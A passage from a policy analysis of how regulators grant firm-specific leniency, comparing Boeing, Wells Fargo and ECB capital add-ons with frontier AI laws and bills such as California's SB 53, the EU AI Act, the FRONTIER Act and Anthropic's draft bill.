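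By 2022 Boeing was going to miss the deadline for two variants, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10. Shepardson (2022), in *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver*, reported that the company had lobbied Congress heavily for months. Its chief executive hinted that it might cancel both aircraft, and its unions warned of job losses. The pilots' union at American Airlines wanted the better alerting system, but the one at Southwest, which had ordered 234 MAX 7s, asked Congress to grant the waiver. Two technical critics of Boeing proposed an upgrade that would probably have cost the company at least $1 billion, but it won little support.

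Congress granted the relief in a government spending law of 29 December 2022. The exemption does not mention Boeing. It covers any application for a type certificate that a manufacturer submitted before 27 December 2020. The conditions, by contrast, refer to the 737 MAX by name. As set out in U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* and its notes, they are:

- From one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, every newly built 737 MAX must have two safety enhancements or their equivalents. One is an additional, calculated measure of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The other lets pilots silence stall and overspeed alarms.
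- From three years after that certification, nobody may operate any 737 MAX without them.
- Boeing, as the holder of the certificate, pays for the changes.
- The FAA briefs Congress every quarter on progress.

False readings of the wing's angle had contributed to both crashes, so the enhancements addressed a real danger. But Congress probably got less from Boeing than the list suggests, because Canadian and European regulators had already said they would require the same retrofits. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reported that many people had considered the retrofits inevitable. Congress mainly added a legal deadline for American aircraft.

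Even that deadline was weaker than it looked, because it depended on when the FAA certified the MAX 10. In 2022 Boeing expected certification in late 2023 at the earliest, which would have required retrofits across the fleet by about late 2026. The FAA certified the aircraft on 20 October 2026, so AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* gives the deadline as October 2029. Because the deadline was not a fixed calendar date, delays to one variant gave airlines three more years to fly the others without the enhancements.

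Congress also granted the relief to avoid a delay that happened anyway. The FAA did not certify the MAX 7 until August 2026, and only after Boeing had made changes, including updates to its alerting system, according to CAPA's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026). Boeing might have had time to build the full alerting system before then, or the extra work might have delayed the aircraft further.

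Boeing received leniency relative to the 2020 standard, although this was not forbearance in the strict sense, because the FAA enforced the law and Congress changed it. The uniform duty made leniency harder to get. Boeing had previously needed only the FAA's agreement, but now it needed a statute, which Congress passed after a public dispute and with conditions.

The scrutiny was still poor. Congressional leaders put the provision in a $1.7 trillion bill that legislators had to accept or reject whole, and rejecting it would have shut down the government. The leaders included it over the objection of Peter DeFazio, whose House committee had led the main congressional investigation of the crashes. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the second crash, complained that Congress had acted without hearings or data.

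A leading AI developer could make the same kind of appeal to a legislature, citing jobs and national competitiveness. It might meet more resistance than Boeing did, because Boeing's main rival, Airbus, is European, while several frontier developers are American and can lobby the same legislators against an extension for a rival.

### Wells Fargo: terms harsher than the general rules

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve prohibited Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes the Federal Reserve's reason, "recent and widespread consumer abuses and other compliance breakdowns". The bank also had to improve its governance and risk management and, according to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), replace three directors. General rules make large banks hold more capital but don't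 stop them from taking more deposits and making more loans. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called the punishment unprecedented.

Anyone could check the cap against the bank's balance sheet, but the conditions for removing it were much harder to check. Wells Fargo had to make the improvements and have an outside firm review them, and then the Federal Reserve made its own assessment. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after the order, that the bank had met the conditions. Its brief statement referred to substantial progress but did not say what the outside reviewers had found. Shareholders and customers therefore had to trust the Federal Reserve's judgement that the faults had been fixed.

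The remaining provisions stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole action. Wells Fargo first had to show that its improvements worked in practice and complete a second outside review. The two-stage release let officials lift the most expensive restriction while keeping some leverage.

The cap lasted partly because it was a moderate penalty that the Federal Reserve could keep in place with little harm to the public. It mainly hurt shareholders, and customers who wanted a loan could go to another bank. The Federal Reserve relaxed the cap once, in April 2020, when it announced a narrow, temporary exception so that Wells Fargo could make more pandemic relief loans to small businesses. Because the order was public and the limit was a single figure, the exception had to be public too.

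Officials fitted this penalty to one bank's conduct, and uniform rules alone would not have produced it. An AI regulator with similar powers could bar a developer with poor security from training a larger model until an outside firm confirmed that the developer had fixed the problem. The regulator would have to choose the limit carefully, because a cap on computing power would restrain a developer less as its engineers learned to do more with the same chips.

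The order is weaker evidence of how supervisors usually behave, because it came after the abuses had become a national scandal, when leniency would have embarrassed the Federal Reserve. Supervisors with the same powers may do much less about a fault that nobody outside the bank has noticed.

### Capital add-ons for individual banks

The Basel framework, a set of international banking standards, combines a common rule with firm-specific terms. Its first pillar requires every bank to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Under the second pillar, supervisors review each bank and can require it to hold more capital. The third pillar requires banks to publish information about their risks and capital.

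The European Central Bank (ECB) applies the second pillar to about 110 large banks through an annual review. Teams of ECB and national supervisors score each bank on its business model, its governance, the risks to its capital and the risks to its access to cash. They combine these into an overall score and propose an add-on, the binding Pillar 2 requirement. The bank sees a draft and can comment before the ECB decides. The ECB also gives each bank non-binding guidance to hold some capital above the requirement.

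Corvina, an invented bank, has risk-weighted assets of €50 billion. Its supervisors worry about its property loans and set an add-on of 2 percent.

| Requirement | Share of risk-weighted assets | Amount | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum | 8% | €4 billion | The same for every bank |
| Pillar 2 add-on | 2% | €1 billion | The ECB, for Corvina alone |
| Buffer for bad years | 2.5% | €1.25 billion | The same for every bank |
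| Total | 12.5% | €6.25 billion | |

Lenient supervisors could set the add-on at 1 percent, which would let Corvina operate with €500 million less capital, but they could not reduce the €4 billion minimum.

In practice, the add-ons do not seem to track risk very well. In 2023 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found that the ECB applied its rules inconsistently, was too lenient towards the highest-risk banks and took too long to make decisions on capital (Cyprus Mail, *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk*, 2023). The court said in its press release, *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement*, that riskier banks did not face proportionately higher requirements. If Corvina took on twice as much risk, for example, its add-on might rise only from 2 to 2.3 percent.

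The auditors told Il Sole 24 Ore that they had concentrated on credit risk, the danger that borrowers won't repay, because the full review was too big to examine. A modest add-on for a risky bank may also have had reasons that a comparison of scores would miss. But the finding is worrying because the auditors found leniency toward the riskiest banks, where it does most harm. Random inconsistency would have left some of those banks with add-ons that were too high.

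In its reply, the ECB (2023) defended judging each bank's treatment of bad loans case by case, in light of its published expectations. It accepted six of the auditors' detailed recommendations in full and two in part, and rejected one. According to Paperjam, the auditors wanted the ECB to revise its method for calculating add-ons, publish the method and issue final decisions within ten months of its data's reference date. Publishing the method would let outsiders ask why a bank with a bad score had a small add-on, which they cannot do from the add-ons alone, which the ECB has published for individual banks since 2020.

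The auditors could look for patterns because the ECB had scored about a hundred banks on one scale. With five AI developers, a pattern would be much harder to distinguish from five sets of special circumstances. An auditor would have to read the regulator's reasons for each decision, and the regulator would have to write them down at the time.

### Who could see the terms, undo them or challenge them

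| Case | Direction compared with the general rule | Publicity | How the terms end | Who could challenge them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Laxer on individual emission limits, stricter on some other matters | Public agreement and progress reports | They expire on a set date unless the parties renew them | Stakeholders during the talks, and citizens in court |
| Boeing | Laxer on alerting, with new duties for all 737 MAXs | Public statute, mostly private bargaining | Only another statute can change them | Legislators and lobbyists before the vote |
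| Wells Fargo | Stricter | Public order, mostly confidential reviews | The Federal Reserve ends them when it finds the conditions met | The bank, before it consented |
| ECB add-ons | Stricter only | Public figures, mostly confidential reasons | The ECB resets them after its regular review | The bank, before an internal review panel or in the EU's courts |

These cases differ sharply in what happens if officials do nothing. Intel would have returned to the ordinary rules on 1 January 2002, and Wells Fargo would have stayed under its cap. But Boeing keeps its relief unless Congress acts again, and a type certificate normally lasts indefinitely. Officials who are busy, or reluctant to upset a firm, will often do nothing, so a concession that expires by default leaves less room for leniency than one that has to be revoked.

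The rights to challenge an add-on are also unequal. A bank that thinks its add-on is too high can go to court, but its depositors and rivals have no comparable way to complain that it is too low. Officials who want to avoid litigation therefore have a reason to choose a low figure. Among these cases, only Intel's gave outsiders much opportunity to contest lenient terms, both during negotiations and, at least in principle, in court.

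A regulator's own staff can sometimes challenge its leniency. The aviation law passed by the U.S. Congress (2020) required the FAA to set up an appeals process for disputes over whether a design complies with requirements. Manufacturers and FAA employees who work on certification can use it. An FAA engineer who thinks a superior has been too easy on a manufacturer can appeal and eventually get a written decision with reasons. But no court can review the outcome, and passengers have no right to start an appeal. An AI law could give the same right to the officials who read developers' test results, since they would be more likely than any outsider to know that a manager had accepted an inadequate submission.

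### A floor with add-ons

A compromise between uniform and firm-specific duties could follow the second pillar. A legislature can set a floor, a uniform minimum that the regulator may add to for particular firms but not reduce. In an AI law, the floor might be ninety days of testing for every developer. The regulator could then require Larkfield to test for another thirty days because half of its safety team had left. An official who wanted to help Larkfield could choose not to require the extra thirty days but could not waive the ninety.

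This restrains leniency more when the floor covers more of the total requirement. The common minimum makes up four-fifths of Corvina's €5 billion requirement, and the add-on makes up the rest. If an AI law required ten days of tests and left the regulator to add the other eighty, officials could excuse a developer from most of the testing by not adding those days, without waiving anything. A legislature might well write such a law, because a low floor is easier to pass and its supporters can say that the regulator will add whatever is needed.

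Leniency over add-ons is also harder to prove. A developer that skips part of the ninety days has clearly breached its obligation, but if the regulator never asks for the extra thirty, there is no breach. With a published method, outsiders could compare the regulator's decision with what the method requires. For example, a developer that loses more than a third of its safety staff could normally have to test for thirty more days, and officials could have to publish their reasons if they decide otherwise.

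The floor rules out some good bargains. Intel's agreement could have been one. Total emissions might have fallen while a single source exceeded its old limit, and a floor made up of separate limits would have forbidden that. Legislators can reduce this problem by defining the floor by results, such as a cap on total emissions, and letting the firm choose how to meet it. That is harder for AI because nobody can yet measure a model's total risk the way they can measure tonnes of a pollutant. Until someone can, a floor for AI developers will have to consist mostly of procedures, such as a minimum period of testing, and will sometimes make a developer follow a procedure that does little good in its case.

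## What the AI laws make uniform and what they leave open

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that set minimum procedural requirements for frontier developers, but the American laws let each developer write most of the procedures itself. Officials enforcing those laws therefore have to judge whether a company kept its own promises, which may differ greatly from another company's.

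### The same duty with different contents

California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework, in which the developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a specified danger level.

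The statute lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased models from theft, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to outside assessment, but it could comply by truthfully saying that it seldom uses outside assessors. The duty to address these subjects is therefore uniform, while the standards are firm-specific. Intel needed EPA's approval for its special terms, but no official has to approve a developer's framework.

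Two published frameworks show how much this can matter. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to safeguards against three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts nuclear and radiological abilities in a separate research category, for which it lists only potential responses. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a danger level that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Once a model reaches that level, the company's own governance body must accept a written safety case before general release.

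Suppose Google and OpenAI each discover that a new model could help someone build a radiological weapon, and each releases it without further safeguards or review. Google would have violated SB 53 by departing from its framework. OpenAI would have a good argument that it had followed its own. California's attorney general could reply that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons, so a framework that barely deals with them is deficient. But the statute requires only a description of how the developer sets its thresholds, and a court might find that OpenAI had supplied one.

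Either company could also change the outcome by revising its framework. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it, and nobody has to approve the change. If Larkfield had promised 90 days of tests, it could cut the promise to 30, release its model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later, which the statute does not clearly forbid. Larkfield would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, so outsiders might notice the missing 60 days, but that would not make the shorter testing a breach.

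Some frameworks contain their own exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. A developer without such a clause would have to amend its framework before doing the same.

No official has excused anything in these cases, but the public gets the same result as if an official had waived a common standard, such as ninety days of tests. SB 53 may even encourage low standards, because a developer that promises ninety days of tests takes on a legal risk that a developer promising "appropriate" tests avoids. This incentive is probably weak, because California's penalties are small.

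The design serves the act's main stated purpose, which is transparency. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently. Letting each company write its own procedures also avoids fixing in law a test that may be obsolete within a year. Anthropic supported the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

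Some duties in SB 53 are the same for every developer. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Officials can compare developers directly on these points. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but each can do so either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies.

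### Four laws at three of the steps

| Law | Scope | Standard | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer's own framework | The developer's reports, incident reports and whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Similar to California's | The developer's own framework | The developer's reports, with a new state office to oversee large developers |
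| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | The developer's own framework | Annual audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | General duties in the act, with details in a voluntary code | Reports to the European Commission, which can also demand documents and test models |

The California statute leaves officials very little discretion over its scope. Nobody can waive it for a named company, and the state's technology department can only recommend new thresholds to the legislature. Unusually, however, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Federal officials could thus release one company from part of a state duty by negotiating a contract that the company could not perform while obeying the statute.

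The EU lets officials adjust the scope case by case. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It could therefore use the same procedure to exempt one company and to cover another that a fixed threshold would have missed.

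New York and Illinois add more at the finding step than at the others. New York requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The office that will oversee them is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. The department may bring experienced supervisors, but state bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones in the studies of rotating examinations. Illinois's audits should make it harder for a developer to hide that it has ignored its framework, but they will do little about a weak framework if auditors check only whether the developer followed it.

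### Europe's code and the firms that did not sign it

The EU act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are uniform but open-ended, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They send officials a safety framework and a report on each model, and normally use outside evaluators.

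OpenAI signed the code, so in Europe it has agreed to assess radiological risks whatever its own framework prioritises. But signatories set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so two of them can reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The act binds all of them whether or not they signed. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies, while a company that has not signed must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. So xAI could rely on the code for safety, as OpenAI could, but had to justify its own approach to copyright and transparency. Meta had to justify its approach to everything the code covers.

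This creates a uniform route and a firm-specific one. The Commission said it would mainly check whether signatories were following the code, and that other companies could expect more requests for information. Meta could therefore be treated more strictly than its rivals. But officials have to judge Meta's substitute measures one by one, and they could accept something weaker than the code without formally relaxing any rule. Outsiders would find this hard to detect unless the Commission published its reasoning.

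Signatories also received some leniency. The Commission announced in advance that, for the first year, it would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith rather than as having broken the rules. Any developer could qualify for this forbearance by signing. The Commission's power to fine these companies began on 2 August 2026.

### Who may punish a breach

In California, only the attorney general can seek a penalty for a breach. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and must review them, but it cannot fine anyone. The act does not require the attorney general to sue, and a rival that waited ninety days while Larkfield waited thirty cannot sue instead.

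Outsiders will also struggle to learn when officials have let a breach go unpunished. The act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's annual summary of them must be anonymous and aggregated. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and can sue if the company retaliates. This makes officials more likely to learn of a breach, but the attorney general can still choose not to act on it.

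The maximum penalties vary widely. The table shows what they would be if Larkfield had annual revenue of $10 billion, or about $27 million a day, and broke a duty for sixty days. The amounts for the two states apply if a court treats the sixty days as one violation. The table also includes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, for comparison.

| Law or bill | Who may act | Largest penalty | For Larkfield |
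|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million for a first violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal attorney general, and state ones that opt in | $1 million per violation per day | $60 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million |

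California's maximum penalty is less than an hour of Larkfield's revenue. A threat to impose it is credible, but the amount would hardly matter to a company racing a rival, which might worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit. The EU's maximum is about eleven days of revenue and could plausibly change a decision about when to release a model.

These amounts are all maximums, so officials can choose a much smaller sum. California's statute ties the amount to the severity of the violation. In Europe, the Commission can decide whether to impose a fine, and it considers the gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments made under the code. Companies that build products on another firm's model can complain to the Commission, and a panel of scientists can formally alert it to a risky model, so at least some outsiders can bring a possible breach to its attention.

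### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It was referred to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The bill resembles SB 53 but adds outside checks and a power to halt a model.

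It has three tiers. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and report incidents. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. "Very large" ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must hire a licensed verifier as well. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the top tier includes about five companies.

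The same commentary supports having no revenue test in the lowest tier, because an earlier draft would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with no revenue from every obligation. But a company that spent $5 billion on AI and had no revenue would still not need a framework or an audit.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising the spending threshold from $10 billion to $15 billion, for example, could free a single company from its verifier. The official would have to consult the public, justify the new figure by the risks that developers pose, and wait at least 180 days before it took effect. These steps would make it difficult to favour a company quietly, but the official could use the power only to release companies from obligations.

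The bill would set a more uniform standard than SB 53 does. It would require the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days of enactment, so a developer could no longer satisfy the law with whatever it chose to write. The bill names the subjects the regulations must address but lets the Under Secretary decide how demanding to be on each.

Verifiers would apply a looser standard, judging whether a company's precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. One verifier might accept a fairly dangerous model because it expects great medical advances, while another might refuse. Each verifier proposes its own tests when it applies for a licence, and developers choose which verifier to hire, so a company could look for one whose tests suit its models.

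#### Checks on the facts

Each year, an auditor reports whether a developer has substantially complied with its framework. As under Gujarat's old arrangement, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The bill forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year would still have a reason to be lenient.

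The rules for verifiers are better. A verifier must send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence on finding that a model it verified was inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. Reporting a problem is therefore safest for the verifier. The Under Secretary can also order a further assessment to check the first, as independent staff repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat.

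Supporters of compulsory checks think the checks are becoming more urgent. Nat Purser, of a research institute that favours audits for all frontier developers, told AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as events happen. This concern is serious because the bill makes developers and verifiers keep the material behind each assessment for five years, which helps little if nobody wrote down why a test was cut short.

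#### What officials must do, and what they may do

Suppose a verifier recommends that Larkfield run the missing sixty days of tests. Larkfield must say within 14 days what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The July text penalises a company for not replying but does not expressly require it to carry out the recommendation. Larkfield could reply promptly that it intends to do nothing. It would have to publish a redacted copy of the report, so the main pressure to act would be embarrassment.

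Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, has made this criticism of outside testing in general. She thinks testers cannot change what companies do without other tools to back them up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns of capture. OpenAI, however, supports the bill.

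If a verifier concludes that inadequate safeguards have created an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, but does not have to. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new written finding. These orders would therefore expire if officials did nothing, unlike Wells Fargo's growth cap, which stayed in place until officials decided to lift it.

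The Secretary also has to disclose more about acting than about declining to act. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, and must send every order to Congress within three days, but no similar rule covers a decision to ignore a verifier's warning. A Secretary who wanted to spare Larkfield could receive a referral and do nothing, and the public might never hear of it. A duty to publish reasons for refusing, after a delay if security required one, would close much of this gap without forcing the Secretary to halt anything.

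The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects a developer from an agency that wants to punish it under another pretext, but it also lets one lenient official block such a restriction.

The federal attorney general may sue over ordinary breaches, and so may state attorneys general who opt in, which reduces the damage a lenient federal attorney general can do. But a federal suit pauses a state's suit over the same violations, and the state can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision. A June draft already gave the federal government this power, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect a company could file a suit and then pursue it slowly,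 or settle it for a small sum in a binding judgment.

### A single federal rule or a federal floor

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The July text has no time limit, whereas the sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, limited its ban on state laws to three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

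Supporters want a single set of duties. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards in a statement released by Rep. Obernolte's office and contrasted them with a patchwork of fifty state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is weaker here than for AI laws in general, because very few small businesses train models using more than 10^26 operations.

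A single rule can still increase leniency by reducing the number of officials who can enforce it. Suppose that three states impose the same duty and each attorney general has a 50 percent chance of overlooking a given breach. If they decide independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 12.5 percent. If one federal official with the same chance of overlooking it replaces them, the figure is 50 percent. The real difference would be smaller, because each state may wait for another to act first and the bill lets states enforce the federal duties unless the federal government sues.

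The current administration's attitude makes this a practical worry. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill much like SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he told the December panel that even a three-year ban on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI".

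Timing is another problem. The July text does not delay its ban on state laws, but it would give developers up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and longer to hire verifiers. In the meantime, large developers across the industry could have no enforceable framework to follow. AVERI, the institute where Purser works, praised the bill in a statement collected by Capitol Releases but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

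On 19 November 2026 Trahan outlined a revision that would replace the ban with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. By some accounts it would also let officials order a developer to make corrections, which the July text did not, though having that power would not oblige them to use it.

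Deciding which law is stronger may be difficult. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is plainly weaker than the bill's 72-hour one. But a state law requiring a simple annual audit of every developer above the computing threshold would be harder to compare with a federal law requiring a thorough assessment of only the five largest. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide such questions. If a federal agency did, it could weaken a state's law for every developer by ruling that it was not more protective.

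Industry may see little benefit in a federal floor, since companies would still have to follow several sets of rules. Alan Butler, of the privacy group EPIC, told the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. If the floor were high enough, states would have less reason to add to it, and companies would get most of the consistency they want.

The revision's prospects are uncertain. Trahan had not released its full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could veto a stricter law. He has encouraged the industry to police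 itself, most visibly through a voluntary accord in September.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, describes the draft as early and private. The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover a company training very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A heavily funded laboratory with no revenue would therefore owe the full set of duties, which it would not under the FRONTIER Act.

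Those familiar duties are to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. Like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

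The largest difference is in how the government could stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

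Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's order takes effect when the developer receives it, and a court reviews it later. Anthropic's draft would require two decisions before anything stopped, which makes forbearance more likely, as it does under the Dodd-Frank procedure for large financial companies. Commerce officials might also not seek a halt at all if they feared losing publicly to a company with better experts.

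There is a reasonable case for requiring a hearing before a judge when a government wants to halt one company's product, because a prior hearing makes it harder to misuse that power, for instance to punish a critic or help a competitor. Anthropic presents its framework as a way to guard against the gravest risks without stifling innovation. But Anthropic would be subject to the power it proposes to limit, so its support for the hearing is weak evidence that one is needed.

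The court requirement applies only to stopping a model, so Congress could keep it and still make other parts of the law stricter. For example, Congress could require the Commerce Department to go to court whenever two independent evaluators reported an imminent danger. Officials could then no longer protect a developer by not going to court, and the judge would still be there to refuse a baseless order.

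## Agreements and official responses involving single AI developers

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, so federal officials have dealt with developers through agreements, requests and occasional orders to a single company. These dealings are the most direct evidence of how officials treat individual developers, but they are few, and officials have kept many of the terms private.

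### Testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with individual developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed them.

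Each agreement is with a single developer, though their contents may be much the same. NIST described the three new ones in identical language but did not say what each company had promised. CAISI has renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. If a statute had imposed the same duties, the administration would have needed Congress to change them.

A developer can hardly breach such an agreement by having a dangerous model. If CAISI found that Larkfield's model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it could tell Larkfield, but the announced terms give it no power to delay the release. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements". CAISI could therefore be lenient only in its findings. It has some reason to be, because it depends on developers for access and is also the industry's main point of contact in the government. But a bad result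 carries no penalty, so a developer gains less from a lenient report than a bank gains from a lenient examiner.

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. Anthropic says that the institute, the US government and several private organisations tested the safeguards on its Fable 5 model in the weeks before its launch in June 2026. Testing by a second government makes it harder for American officials to play down a bad result, provided the British testers are free to publish their findings.

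### OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California

OpenAI has made much more specific promises, which a court can enforce. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and holds charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object under charity law when it planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit.

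Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review in October 2024. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and in late October 2025 both said they would not object. The main safety terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

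- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend all of the company's board meetings.
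- Senior company staff make themselves available to California's attorney general every quarter, and more often if needed.
- The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change, and the nonprofit pays for them.

A San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the California memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Its terms would therefore survive a change of attorney general, whereas CAISI's agreements changed with the administration.

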